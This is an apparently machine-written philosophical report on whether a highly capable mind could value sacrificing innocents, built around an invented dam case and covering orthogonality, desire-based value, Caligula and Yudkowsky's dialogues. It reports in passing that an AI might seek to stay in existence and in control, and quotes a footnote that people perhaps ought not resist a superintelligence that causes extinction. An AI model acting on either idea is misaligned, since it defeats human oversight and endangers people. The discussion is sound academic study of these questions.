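# Could a highly capable mind regard sacrificing innocents as good, and can agents be judged by their outcomes?

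## What the question asks

Philosophers and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have asked what a highly capable mind would value. This report covers two questions, and the first is whether a highly capable mind could exist that regards sacrificing innocent people as good. The answer bears on an old dispute in ethics, because some philosophers hold that a thing is good only so far as somebody desires it, and an agent that desired people's deaths is a test case for that view.

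The other question is about evidence. Outsiders can usually see what an agent causes but have to guess why. Cruelty, indifference, error and a good reason nobody else knows can all lead to the same deaths, so it is unclear how far anyone can judge an agent by its outcomes. Both questions depend on words with several meanings, especially "good", and an invented case helps to keep those meanings apart.

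### The dam

A powerful agent runs a dam. It might be a person, a ministry or a machine. One night it opens the gates, and a village of 40 people downstream drowns. The villagers had done nothing to provoke it. Four explanations fit:

- The agent was cruel: it wanted the villagers dead.
- The agent was indifferent. It wanted the electricity that the extra flow would generate, knew that the village would drown, and gave the deaths no weight either way.
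- The agent had a good reason, hidden from everyone else. It foresaw a failure of the dam that would have killed 10,000 people, and it released the water to prevent this.
- The agent was mistaken, and believed that the village was empty.

Opening the gates causes the same flood whatever the agent intended, so someone who knows only how many people died can't tell which of these explanations is correct.

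Unlike cruelty, indifference or concern for the 10,000, a false belief about the village doesn't show what the agent values. If the agent wrongly thought the village was empty when it opened the gates, outsiders can't tell whether it would have kept them shut had it known the truth.

### Ends and means

Hardly anyone wants electricity for itself. If asked why it opened the gates, the indifferent agent could truthfully answer that it wanted the power, perhaps to run a smelter. It might want the smelter for the metal, and so on, until it reached something it wanted but could give no further reason for wanting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) gives a similar chain, which starts with the question of why it is good to help people in need. One might answer that it is good to satisfy their needs, and then that satisfying them brings pleasure, but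 eventually one can only reply that the thing just is good.

Something has *final value* for an agent if the agent wants it for its own sake, and *instrumental value* if the agent wants it because it leads to something else the agent wants.

These definitions concern what an agent wants, whereas the encyclopedia's chain concerns what is good, and the two are easily confused. Langton (2007) starts from Christine Korsgaard's complaint that moral philosophy has become confused by missing two distinctions. The first is between things people value for their own sakes and things they value for the sake of something else. The second is between things that have their value in themselves and things that don't. Saying that the villagers' deaths have final value for the cruel agent describes the agent but leaves open whether the deaths are good.

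Something is good *for* someone when it is in their interest. Health is good for a villain in this sense, but a person who knows what the villain does with it might deny that it is morally good, and might even, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows, call it intrinsically bad. Likewise, the electricity may have been good for the agent that ran the dam, but that doesn't settle whether the agent did well to get it.

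### Three ways to regard a sacrifice as good

An agent may regard the deaths in the village as good by wanting them for their own sake, by wanting them as a means to something else, or by sincerely judging that bringing them about is morally good.

*Cruelty*, strictly speaking, is wanting others to suffer or die for its own sake. *The Poison in the Snake's Fang* (Hassan, 2025), a study of the nineteenth-century philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer's views on malice, illustrates this with the film *Reservoir Dogs*. A jewellery robbery goes wrong, and the robbers shoot people as they flee. One of them, Mr. Pink, does not want to kill anybody but is willing to if they block his escape. Mr. Blonde shoots the shop's staff, apparently for pleasure, although this wrecks the job and endangers him too. Later he tells a captured policeman that he will torture him regardless of what he knows, because he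 does not want information. Schopenhauer would class Mr. Pink as an egoist, because he treats other people's pain as at most a means, and Mr. Blonde as malicious, because he seeks their pain as an end.

Hassan argues that Mr. Blonde could not enjoy the policeman's pain without a prior interest in it, and that this interest makes him cruel. Someone who did not care whether the policeman suffered would not enjoy his suffering. This answers the objection that Mr. Blonde is after his own pleasure, so that the pain is only a means for him too. Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century bishop and moralist, used the same argument against the claim that all kindness is selfish.

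An agent that wants deaths as a means needs them for its plan to succeed. Suppose a tyrant drowns the village to frighten the next valley into paying its taxes. If the villagers slipped away the night before, his plan would fail. The indifferent agent at the dam has no use for the deaths, since its turbines would spin just as well over an empty village. *Indifference* means giving the suffering or death of others no weight either way. An indifferent agent does not regard the sacrifice as good in any of the three senses, but it also fails to regard it as bad, and the victims die all the same. The best-known imaginary machine in the AI literature, which Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* borrows from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, turns all matter into paperclips, including human beings, though it has no hostility toward them.

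A person can sincerely judge an act right without wanting to do it, or want to do something they judge wrong. An official who releases the water to save 10,000 people may judge this right and hate doing it. A murderer may want his victim dead and know that killing him is wrong. Philosophers also discuss the *amoralist*, who can say correctly what morality requires but is not moved by it. Dung describes amoralists who write excellent ethics papers and give sound moral advice but feel no inclination to follow it. Philosophers dispute whether such a person's moral judgements are sincere. According to *motivational internalism*, anyone who sincerely judges an act right is thereby at least somewhat moved to do it, so an internalist will say that the unmoved ethics professor is using moral words without making moral judgements.

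### Trade-offs and cruelty

In ordinary speech, to sacrifice something is to give up a thing one values for something one values more. By that standard, the cruel and indifferent agents sacrifice nobody, because they lose nothing they care about when the village drowns. Only the agent that foresaw the dam's failure and counted the 40 lives as a real loss made a sacrifice in the full sense, since it accepted those deaths so that more people could live.

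Trade-offs of this kind have respectable defenders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one fundamental form of consequentialism, on which an act's rightness depends only on whether its consequences are intrinsically better than those of any other act open to the agent. The agent must therefore compare every available act, not just weigh 40 deaths against 10,000. If it could have sounded a siren an hour beforehand and emptied the village, then opening the gates without warning was wrong by the consequentialist's own standard. Other moralists would condemn the act even if there were no siren, because they hold that nobody may kill 40 innocent people to rescue others. They disagree with the consequentialist about what the agent may do, but they need not think it cruel, and both sides can agree that it did not want the villagers to die.

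The trade-off differs from cruelty in how the agent would choose if it could have the benefit without the deaths. The agent with the hidden reason would gladly accept an offer to relieve the dam and spare the village. The cruel agent would refuse, or would accept and feel cheated. The indifferent agent would not care whether the village was spared, as long as the power was the same.

Dung remarks in a footnote that a morally adequate superintelligence (an AI vastly superior to humans in intellect) might cause humanity's extinction if that were morally good, and that people then probably ought not to resist it. Few readers will find this condition easy to imagine, but the remark shows that approving of mass death is different from being cruel. Someone could think a capable mind could do the first without thinking it could be the second.

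### Whether desire makes things good

So far, "good" has meant whatever an agent wants or approves of. Philosophers disagree about whether anything is good apart from that.

On the *desire-based view of value*, a thing is good only because, and only so far as, some agent desires it. Thomas Hobbes stated this view early and bluntly in *Of the Interior Beginnings of Voluntary Motions, Commonly Called the Passions*, a chapter of his *Leviathan* (1651). He wrote that whatever a man desires, he "for his part calleth good", and whatever he hates he calls evil. Hobbes thought people always use these words relative to the speaker, because there is "nothing simply and absolutely so". Under a government, the sovereign sets a common rule of good and evil, and people in a dispute can accept an arbitrator who sets one for them. Hobbes held that even these common rules come from persons and not from the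 nature of the things themselves.

In *Aristotle and Kant on the Source of Value*, Korsgaard (1986) discusses the appeal and the difficulties of views of this family, which she calls subjectivism. They appeal to people because most good things do seem to be good because humans take an interest in them, and human bodies, minds and circumstances explain that interest. But people also believe that they sometimes want things that are not good, while subjectivism seems to imply that anything anyone desires is good, other things being equal. Her example of a hard case is a malicious pleasure. A subjectivist can say that nobody should bring it about, because of the pain it causes others, but cannot readily say that the pleasure, taken on its own, is bad. An objectivist such as the philosopher G. E. Moore, who holds that a thing's goodness is independent of anyone's desires, can easily say this,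 but must then explain why people care about what is good. Korsgaard also describes a middle way, which she finds in Aristotle and Kant, in which desires supply the first reasons for pursuing an end, but the end is good only if those reasons pass a further test of sufficiency.

*Moral realism* is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone desires or believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) uses the term in a weaker sense, in which a realist need only hold that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of them are true. The same encyclopedia's *Moral Anti-Realism* usually uses the stronger sense, which also requires the facts to be objective, and illustrates objectivity with the example of a diamond. A diamond is made of carbon whatever anyone thinks, but it is worth $1,000 only because people treat it as worth that much. A moral realist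 in the strong sense thinks the wrongness of drowning a village for fun is like the carbon, while on the desire-based view goodness is more like the price.

A person can reject the desire-based view without being a moral realist. Noncognitivists hold that moral judgements express attitudes such as disapproval and do not aim at truth. Error theorists hold that moral judgements aim at truth but are never true. Both reject realism, and neither has to say that desire makes things good. The label "subjectivism" is also confusing because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it commonly stands for a narrower claim in the theory of moral language, that a person who calls stealing wrong is reporting his own disapproval of stealing.

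### From ability to effects

"Highly capable" also needs a definition, and the usual one is narrow. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, defines intelligence as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", and Dung likewise treats it as the ability to attain arbitrary goals. Neither definition includes wisdom, decency or good sense about what to pursue. Bostrom illustrates this with the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he never cares about pains on a future Tuesday. Parfit thought the man irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that and asks readers to grant only that such a man could be very good at getting what he wants.

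On this definition of intelligence, the answer to the question about possible minds affects the question about evidence. If Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* is correct, almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, so observers cannot infer what the agent at the dam values from how intelligent it is. Its intelligence is still evidence about what it believed, since a very capable agent is less likely to be wrong about whether people live in a village. But a brilliant operator might be cruel, or indifferent, or might have seen a crack in the dam that no engineer had noticed. If great intelligence did rule out cruel goals, observers could dismiss cruelty as an explanation before looking at any evidence from the valley.

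Even if the thesis is correct, observers can use more than a mind's effects to predict its motives. Bostrom lists three other methods. If the mind's designers were competent, it will probably pursue the goal they meant it to have. If somebody made it by copying a human brain, it may have kept human motives, although the copying or later enhancement could have corrupted them. And some intermediate aims, such as staying in existence, are useful for almost any final goal, so observers can expect them of an agent they know almost nothing about. This last method helps little at the dam, because a cruel operator and a kind one would both want to stay in control of the gates. The other two require knowing where the agent came from and having some confidence in whoever made it.

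The agent could explain itself, but so could a liar, and Hassan notes that Schopenhauer thought people often hide malice behind moral talk. Hobbes was even more pessimistic about reading other people. In the introduction to *Leviathan*, he granted that actions sometimes reveal a person's design, but he said that inferring it from actions without comparing them with one's own, and without considering the circumstances, is "to decipher without a key". The key was introspection, because he thought everyone has the same passions, even though the objects of those passions differ. He concluded that whoever looks into himself and sees what he does when he hopes or fears will know how others hope and fear.

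That method works only for minds built like the observer's own. In Bostrom's view, an artificial mind need not care at all about food, injury, offspring or reputation, and its one fundamental goal might be to count the grains of sand on a beach. Observers who cannot assume that such an agent shares their passions, and who know little about how it was made, have to start from what it does. Computer scientists have methods for inferring values from behaviour, called inverse reinforcement learning, but these face the same difficulty as the investigator who arrives at the dam to find the gates open and the village under water.

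## The argument that a desire-based view of value would make cruelty good

Suppose the agent at the dam was a man, and the investigators found his diary. They learn from it that he wanted the villagers dead and had no further purpose in mind. If the desire-based view of value is correct, they also seem to have learned that the drowning was good, because somebody desired it. Many philosophers think that no view with this consequence can be true. Their argument runs as follows:

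1. A thing is good only because, and only so far as, some agent desires it.
2. An agent could coherently desire the suffering and death of innocent people for its own sake.
3. So the suffering and death of innocent people could be good, at least for that agent.
4. But the suffering and death of innocent people would not be good, whoever desired it.
5. So the desire-based view, stated in premise 1, is false.

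The argument works only if "good" means the same thing throughout, and the words "at least for that agent" put this in doubt. If "good" is always relative to the speaker, as Hobbes thought, then the operator who calls the drowning good does not contradict the villagers who call it evil. Steps 3 and 4 could then both be true without anyone giving up premise 1. To refute Hobbes, a critic has to mean something stronger by step 4, either that the drowning is not good, where "good" is not relative to anyone, or that even the operator had no good reason to bring it about. Hobbes would deny both. The critic's evidence is that most people who condemn a massacre think they are saying more than that they oppose it.

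Some defenders of the desire-based view avoid making goodness relative. In the version Korsgaard discusses, everyone's desires count, so the drowning was bad on balance because one man wanted it and 40 people wanted to live. Most people would want that verdict, but it depends on how many people wanted each outcome. If the operator had sold tickets and thousands of spectators had badly wanted to see the flood, their desires might have outweighed those of the villagers.

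### The older argument about God's will

Philosophers first used this kind of argument against the idea that the gods, or God, make things good by wanting them. In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates questions a man who is sure that piety requires him to prosecute his own father for murder. Euthyphro defines the pious as what the gods love. Socrates points out that the gods of Greek myth quarrel, so the same act could be both pious and impious. Euthyphro revises his definition to what all the gods love, and Socrates asks whether they love the pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. Euthyphro says they love it because it is pious, and so admits that something other than their love makes it pious. If he had said that it is pious because they love it, he would have had to accept that anything they loved would be pious, including murder.

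Gottfried Leibniz made this point about the Christian God in section 2 of his *Discourse on Metaphysics* (1686). His opponents held that God's works are good only because God made them. Leibniz answered that this view gives no reason to praise God, who would have deserved the same praise for doing the exact opposite. He also held that every act of will requires a prior reason. He added that if God's will alone made things just, God would fit the description of a tyrant, for whom justice is whatever pleases the most powerful.

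A believer can reply that God is loving by nature and could never will cruelty. This blocks the argument at premise 2, although Socrates would ask whether a loving nature is good because God has it. A defender of the desire-based view can't make a similar reply, because that view covers every possible agent and nobody thinks they are all loving by nature.

### Why power does not make an agent right

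The operator could drown the villagers because he controlled the gates, but that does not show that he was right to. Suppose a stronger crew had locked him out of the control room. If his power had made the drowning good, it would have stopped being good when he lost control, even though nothing about the drowning itself had changed. The desire-based view does not favour the strong either. The villagers' desire to live is as much a desire as the operator's desire to kill them, and his control of the gates only gives him the means to satisfy his.

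Hobbes made an exception for God. In a later chapter of *Leviathan*, he derived God's right to rule people from God's irresistible power. Leibniz's remark about tyrants is a fair answer, since such power explains why disobeying would be foolish but doesn't settle whether it would be wrong.

A very capable agent may also know more than its critics, and then its advice deserves attention. But critics who take the advice are deferring to its knowledge, and they are still responsible for what they do. In *Is Morality Given?*, a 2008 dialogue by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, two invented speakers disagree about the nature of morality, but both accept that "I was following God's orders" is no excuse. One of them extends this to orders from a government or a hypothetical superintelligence.

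Power over other people's desires is a harder case for the desire-based view. An agent that could rewrite the villagers' minds might make them want to drown. On the simplest version of the view, the drowning would then be good for everyone concerned, and the agent would have made it good by tampering with its victims. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an article in an online reference work, tests theories of value with a similar case, a pill that makes whoever takes it think it right to murder 12-year-olds in secret. Nobody should reason that taking the pill is fine because the murders will be all right afterwards. Anyone who holds that desires create value has to explain what is wrong with that reasoning.

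### Coherent Caligula

Premise 2 requires an agent whose desire to be cruel doesn't depend on confusion and doesn't conflict with other things he wants more. The existence of cruel people isn't enough to establish this premise, because their cruel desires may fail either condition.

The standard example is an ideally coherent version of the Roman emperor Caligula, who thinks he has reason to torture people for fun. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* traces the example to Allan Gibbard's 1999 essay on Korsgaard's lectures, and treats it as a familiar complaint against constructivism. Constructivists hold that facts about an agent's reasons consist in what follows from the agent's own view of what is better or worse. Sharon Street's version, one of the best developed, starts from an agent's judgements about reasons rather than from bare desires. The complaint still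 applies to her view, because both views make value depend on the agent's own attitudes.

Street does not let agents make anything true just by asserting it. If a woman judges that she must get to Rome immediately, and flying is the only way, she has a reason to fly even if she doesn't know this. If someone with a nut allergy thinks he has decisive reason both to eat a bowl of chili containing nuts and to live a long and healthy life, the second judgement takes priority because many more of his other judgements support it. The historical Caligula may well have been incoherent by these tests. Officers of his guard killed him in AD 41, and if he cared more about staying alive than about tormenting people, he had reason by his own standards to behave better.

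The imaginary Caligula has no such conflict. He knows what torture is like for the victim, pursues it effectively, and has no deeper value that it frustrates. Korsgaard would say he must still be mistaken, because her Kantian constructivism holds that some moral judgements follow from every possible point of view. The mistake is hard to find. Caligula thinks his own pain matters, but he can think so without thinking that everyone's pain matters. If the first belief logically entailed the second, he would contradict himself by holding only the first, and he doesn't seem to. Street agrees that he is possible, so she accepts premise 2.

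It wouldn't help much if Caligula wavered. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* describes a person in a café who judges both that she ought to have the soup rather than the salad and that she ought to have the salad rather than the soup, while knowing that she can't have both. Street holds that people who contradict themselves so directly have made no real judgement. It seems to follow that the person has no reason to choose either lunch, which is absurd if both are cheap and nourishing. A Caligula who was just as torn between torturing a prisoner and sparing him would seem to have no reason to spare him, which is hardly better than the original result.

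The same article mentions the opposite complaint, about indifference. On a constructivist view, it is unclear why someone who sees no reason to save a drowning child would have one, even if the rescue required no sacrifice. The smelter-owner who opened the gates for electricity is in this position. A critic who dislikes what the desire-based view implies about cruelty should also dislike what it implies about him.

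### The man who does not mind agony on Tuesdays

Premise 2 would still be doubtful if some final desires were irrational in themselves, however well they fitted with the rest of a person's mind. Parfit imagined a man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays to try to show that some desires are irrational in this way. Street defended the man in a 2009 paper. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a short reply by the philosopher Richard Chappell, sets out her two ways of reading the case.

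On one reading, the man's preferences change at midnight. On Monday he cheerfully books an agonising operation for the next day, and on Tuesday he regrets it and tries to cancel. His Monday and Tuesday selves are then almost like two people in conflict, and his apparent fault may be that one mistreats the other. On the other reading, he is still indifferent when Tuesday comes. He feels the pain but is detached from it, as a Buddhist monk might be when walking on hot coals. Street argues that such a person, whom she calls Indy, does not clearly suffer in the ordinary way, so he is not obviously irrational.

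Chappell thinks that Indy is not the man Parfit had in mind. If Indy were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could notice that he had stopped minding pain and infer that it was Tuesday. His preference follows a difference in how pain feels to him, whereas Parfit's man cares about the day as such. Chappell therefore offers the man a choice between intense suffering on a Tuesday and moderate suffering on a Wednesday. On the Tuesday, experimenters would trick him into believing it was Wednesday so that he couldn't detach himself. If he chooses Wednesday, he does mind suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, he has picked the worse suffering because of its date, which Chappell still finds irrational.

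Chappell's test makes the example much cleaner, but its verdict still depends on intuition, and a reader who shares that intuition need not extend it to Caligula. The Tuesday man distinguishes between two experiences that feel exactly alike, and he can point to nothing about them that explains the distinction. Caligula can say that he likes torture because it hurts, so his preference, though vile, is not arbitrary in the same way. If his desire is irrational after all, Parfit would have a reason to say that it creates no value. But a mind could still have that desire and act on it very effectively, as Bostrom said of the Tuesday man.

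### Accepting the conclusion and refusing it

Street accepts that an ideally coherent Caligula is possible and would have conclusive reason to torture people for fun, a conclusion most people find intolerable. But she is describing only what follows from his point of view. His victims still have every reason to resist, and anyone who cares about them has reason to help. Street does give up the claim that Caligula is making a mistake. On her view, whether people have reason to be moral depends on the values they happened to start with, and someone who started with different enough values would have no such reason.

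Parfit rejected this kind of conclusion, and his best-known argument against it uses an agent's own suffering instead of other people's. Shemmer (2020), in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, explains that until 2011 most if not all subjectivists held that only a person's present desires give him reasons, apart from reasons to take the means to what he already wants. If someone doesn't care at all now about agony he will suffer next year, these subjectivists have to say that he has no reason now to prevent it. Parfit thought he plainly does have a reason, and concluded that subjectivism is false. This argument has the same structure as the cruelty argument, with the agent's future self in place of the victim, and many people find it more convincing because its appeal doesn't depend on altruism.

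The philosopher David Sobel tried to save subjectivism from Parfit's argument by proposing that if a person will later have a reason to get something, he has a reason now to help bring it about. Agony is by definition a state that people want to be out of while they are in it, so anyone who will be in agony will then have a reason to avoid it, and Sobel's principle gives them a reason to avoid it now. Shemmer objects that the defence is circular. Sobel says that following the principle serves a person's concerns, but this assumes that future concerns already count, which is the question at issue. The principle also has implausible implications. A scholar who will one day lose all intellectual interests and care only for money would have to start working now for the riches he will want then. Shemmer, a subjectivist himself, thinks that future reasons only sometimes have authority in the present.

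Even if Sobel is right about agony, his principle gives Caligula no reason to spare his victims. It transfers reasons only between times in one person's life, but the agony here is the prisoner's. To show that Caligula has a reason to stop, a subjectivist would need a principle that transfers reasons from the prisoner to the torturer. The subjectivist would also have to justify that principle by something Caligula cares about, but Caligula cares about nothing that would do so.

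Parfit thinks no transfer is necessary, because agony gives people reasons directly. *Does Anything Matter* summarises him as holding that people can see that they have a reason to avoid future agony, whether or not they now care about it, just as they can see that 1 + 1 = 2. They can also have reasons to prevent the agony of others, though other considerations may defeat those reasons. Caligula would then have a reason to stop, and by not caring he would be failing to respond to it. In *Responses*, Parfit (2017) goes further, claiming that if there were no irreducibly normative facts, nothing would matter, since nobody would have any reason to care about anything. Street has replied that Parfit conflates two claims. She agrees with him that there are normative truths and that people have some idea of what they are, but she denies that those truths hold independently of everyone's attitudes.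 She thinks that being certain of them does not show that they are independent in this way.

Street's reply is good, because we would expect a person to be certain that torture is bad whether it was bad independently of attitudes or the person simply hated it. But the reply does not make her conclusion about Caligula easier to believe. The cruelty argument shows that nobody can consistently hold all three of these claims: an agent's own attitudes settle what it has reason to do, a coherent Caligula is possible, and he would have no reason to torture anyone. Which claim to give up depends on which one a person is least sure of, and many people are surer of the third than of any theory of value.

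### Whether better-informed desires would still be cruel

The desire-based view looks most vulnerable when it counts every desire, including those that rest on ignorance. Many of its defenders therefore count only the desires that an agent would have after learning more and thinking harder. Arbital attributes one version to Yudkowsky, which extends an agent's present way of making decisions by giving the agent more knowledge of the facts, more time to consider arguments, and a better understanding of itself, perhaps with more self-control. Someone who asks a friend for orange juice would ask for lemonade if he knew that the fridge held only lemonade. A man who wants revenge on the Capulets might give up the idea after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations. A man who campaigns to outlaw green shoes, supposedly out of goodwill, might drop the campaign if he saw how much bitterness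 toward their wearers was behind it.

Some cruelty would disappear in the same way. If the operator hated the villagers because he thought they had poisoned his brother, he would stop wanting them dead once he learned that his brother had died of typhoid. But that desire for revenge rests on a false belief. Mr. Blonde, the robber in *Reservoir Dogs*, already knows that torturing the policeman will get him nothing, and knowing more about how much it hurts would only make him want to do it more.

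Arguments and self-knowledge are more promising, but both depend on what the agent already cares about. The talk about revenge works on a man who cares what happens to civilisations. The campaigner is ashamed of his bitterness because he wanted to act from kindness. A coherent Caligula who examined himself would find a love of cruelty that he already knew about and approved of. More self-control might even make him worse by helping him suppress an occasional twinge of pity. Arbital concedes the general point for the machine that turns everything into paperclips. No moral argument would change the machine's behaviour, and it makes no error of reasoning in ignoring such arguments.

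Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI, has a related worry about people who define the normative truth as whatever they would conclude after enough reflection. Nothing seems to constrain where such an inquiry ends up. Carlsmith imagines it veering toward "maximize bricks!" If it stayed on that course, maximising bricks would be right by their definition.

A defender could avoid such results by counting only the desires of an idealised version of the agent who is compassionate and fair-minded. Caligula's taste for torture would then have no weight. But the defender would need a reason to idealise the agent as compassionate rather than ruthless. If the reason is that compassion is good, then its goodness doesn't depend on the ideal agent's desires, and the view again faces the question Socrates put to Euthyphro.

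Arbital answers by changing whose desires matter. A person who asks what is right is asking about an idealised version of the mind he actually has, so neither the murder pill nor the existence of Caligula changes the answer. This preserves the ordinary judgement that torture is wrong, but makes it depend on what sort of mind the speaker has. Idealisation alone removes only the cruel desires that depend on mistakes. Those are probably most of the cruel desires that people actually have, but the cruelty argument relies on the ones that remain.

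### The stone tablet

The same style of argument also works against moral realists. In *The Moral Void*, another essay from 2008, Yudkowsky addresses people who think that morality has a source beyond human beings, perhaps in the fabric of the universe or the structure of logic. He asks them to imagine that this source is a stone tablet, and that they read it and find the inscription "Pain Is Good". He then asks what they would have wished to find there instead, and why they should not simply act on that.

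This can be put in the same form as the earlier argument. Suppose that what is good does not depend on what anyone desires. Then the independent truth could have been that pain is good, and if it had been, people would have had to promote pain. But they would not have had to, so goodness does depend on desire. *Is Morality Given?* connects this to the argument about God. Subhan, a speaker who thinks morality is a kind of preference, recalls the old question of why anyone should follow God's commands and tells his opponent to substitute "morality" for "God". He argues that if a tablet read "Thou Shalt Murder" and gave no justification, the reader would still have to decide whether to obey it, and that obeying would express the reader's own preference.

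His opponent Obert replies that this doesn't follow. A person's own motives lead him to be moral, but morality may still be more than his motives. People also decide for themselves whether to believe a proof, and nobody infers from this that mathematics is a preference. Subhan has shown that a moral truth can't make anyone obey it, which realists can accept. Even realists who are motivational internalists can say that the tablet's reader has not yet judged the inscription to be true.

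One reader of *The Moral Void* commented that he would obey the tablet, and that if it endorsed pain, he would conclude that his intuition against pain was wrong. He said he could not just write his own tablet from his intuitions, because a psychopath could do the same. His position is consistent, and it connects the two arguments. Yudkowsky's invitation to write one's own tablet is appealing when the writer is kind, but a cruel writer such as Caligula could accept it too.

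Yudkowsky's worry is partly practical. He thinks belief in a higher authority can work as an "off-switch" for people's ordinary moral reactions, and he cites a 1966 study by the Israeli psychologist Georges Tamarin as evidence. By Yudkowsky's account, Tamarin gave 1,066 schoolchildren aged 8 to 14 the Biblical story of the fall of Jericho, in which Joshua's army kills everyone in the city, "both men and women, young and old", and asked them whether Joshua and the Israelites had acted rightly. A control group of 168 children answered a similar question about the same events set in a Chinese kingdom 3,000 years ago, with a "General Lin" in place of Joshua.

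| Answer | Joshua (1,066 children) | General Lin (168 children) |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 66% | 7% |
| Partially disapproved | 8% | 18% |
| Totally disapproved | 26% | 75% |

If the figures are right, the difference is enormous, and the events can't explain it because they were the same in both versions. Yudkowsky attributes it to religion, but national loyalty could explain some or all of it, because the Chinese version also removed a hero the children probably knew and an army they may have seen as their ancestors. To separate the two explanations, Tamarin would have needed a version in which a foreign army killed at God's command, or one in which the Israelites killed without it. Whichever explanation is right, the study concerns how people judge, not what makes a judgement true. It supports Yudkowsky's warning that people can come to approve of a massacre when the right name is attached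 to it. It doesn't support the claim that there is no moral truth for the children to have been wrong about, and anyone who says they were wrong about Jericho is relying on some standard other than the children's approval.

### Whether the tablet could have been different

Realists have a more direct reply: pain could not have been good. They hold that basic moral truths are necessary, like those of arithmetic. Someone who found a tablet inscribed "2 + 2 = 5" would conclude that whoever carved it had made a mistake, rather than wonder whether to obey it. A realist can say the same about a tablet inscribed "Pain Is Good".

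Parfit's *Responses* provides much of the support for this reply. He compares some truths about reasons with logical and mathematical truths, which nobody discovers by experiment. He thinks neither kind has weighty implications about what exists, so mathematicians need not fear that arithmetic is false because there are no numbers. On this account, the universe contains nothing like a tablet whose inscription could have been different. Arbital objects to irreducible labels of rightness attached to events, on the ground that nobody could make murder good by swapping the labels. That objection is fair against a realist who believes in such labels, but it doesn't apply to Parfit, who does not believe in them.

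The two arguments also differ if moral truths are necessary. The argument against the desire-based view requires only that an agent with cruel desires be possible, and there is good reason to think one is. The argument against realism works only if pain could be good, which a realist has no reason to accept. Yudkowsky's question therefore does not refute realism, though it can refute the view that morality is whatever some authority, text or trend of the universe happens to dictate.

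The tablet is harder to dismiss when it is treated as a question about what people can know. People might be wrong about the basic moral truths even if those truths could not have been different, just as mathematicians can be wrong about a conjecture that is necessarily true or necessarily false. Subhan asks Obert whether humanity could be irrevocably mistaken about murder, and Obert says only that it doesn't seem likely. Subhan also finds it a remarkable coincidence that a morality independent of human beings would approve of love and happiness, which natural selection would have led people to value anyway.

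Street turned the same thought into a well-known argument in 2006. As Katzke summarises it in *Debunking Debunking's Debunkers*, if evolutionary psychology is roughly right, people's moral beliefs follow evolutionary pressures rather than independent moral truths, so a realist should conclude that people have no moral knowledge. Katzke also describes the philosopher Katia Vavova's reply that this reasoning works only if it leads to scepticism about everything. If evolution discredits moral beliefs because people can't check them without relying on other moral beliefs, it may also discredit beliefs about the physical world, since people can't check their senses without using them.

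Evolution had some tendency to make eyesight accurate, because people who saw cliffs where there were none, or missed the real ones, would have left fewer descendants. But it is much less clear that people who got the moral truth wrong would have had fewer children. A realist can answer that people recognise that agony is bad simply by understanding what it is, as Parfit thought, and that no selection for moral accuracy was necessary. But Caligula understands agony at least as well as his victims' friends do, and he has drawn the opposite conclusion. The realist must therefore explain what a mind like his has missed when it calls torture good.

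## What a cruel mind would mean by "good"

When Caligula calls torture good, his critics can say that he is wrong about goodness or that he means something else by the word. If he means something else, the disagreement is only apparent, as when an American and an Englishman argue about whether footballers may pick up the ball. In that case he has made no claim about goodness, so the cruelty argument can't use what he says against a theory of goodness.

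### Whether people want only what seems good to them

Thomas Aquinas held in the thirteenth century that whatever people desire, they desire as good in some respect. This thesis, which philosophers call the *guise of the good*, implies that even Caligula sees something good in torture. It holds that a person wants a thing because it seems good to him, and he can be wrong about that, whereas on the desire-based view of value, wanting a thing makes it good.

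Elizabeth Anscombe gave the thesis its best-known modern defence in *Intention* (1957). She imagined a man who says he wants a saucer of mud. People would ask what for, and if he said for nothing, they would not understand him. He has to say what is desirable about the mud, and then the questions can stop. Anscombe applied the same test to Satan in John Milton's *Paradise Lost*, who says "Evil be thou my good". She thought he could pass it. If asked what was good about evil, he could answer that choosing it kept him free, because his will then submitted to nobody.

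David Velleman objected in 1992 that this Satan still loves the good and merely looks for it in an odd place. People in despair or a self-destructive mood can want things because they think them bad. Velleman explained that nobody can believe a thing while regarding it as false, because belief aims at truth. Desire aims only at what is attainable, so people can want what they regard as bad without contradiction. In *Reasons without Rationalism* (2007), Kieran Setiya made a related objection about action, that someone who acts for a reason must have some idea of why he is acting but need not think the reason a good one.

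A defender can reply that the despairing man does see some good in destruction, such as relief, and perhaps he does. But if merely feeling drawn to a thing counts as seeing good in it, we learn very little from the thesis about the cruel operator at the dam. The drowning attracted him, but he might still have had no opinion about whether it was morally good. To find out what a cruel mind could mean by "good", we need examples of minds that have such a word, argue about how to apply it, and apply it to killing, and Yudkowsky has invented several.

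### The Space Cannibals

In *Is Morality Given?*, Subhan, who thinks morality is a kind of preference, describes an alien species that evolved from carnivores and spent most of its history eating its own kind. These Space Cannibals think killing is fun. When the authorities condemn someone to death for driving through a traffic light, the public bids for the right to tear out his throat. Their society holds together because they have a fierce sense of honour and never kill anyone they have promised not to kill. They also take out vengeance contracts with private assassins. Subhan stipulates that no fact or argument could ever convince them that murder is wrong, or that they should change themselves to see it differently.

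Obert, his opponent, doubts that such a species is possible. Subhan replies that a mind is a physical device, and that for every possible mind that values a thing, there is another that disvalues it equally. Obert then suggests that killing might be right in the aliens' own very different world. Subhan imagines them landing on Earth and slitting human throats while laughing, and Obert immediately says that they are mistaken. Subhan asks which step of their reasoning is wrong. Obert doesn't know, but he guesses that they have "a bad axiom".

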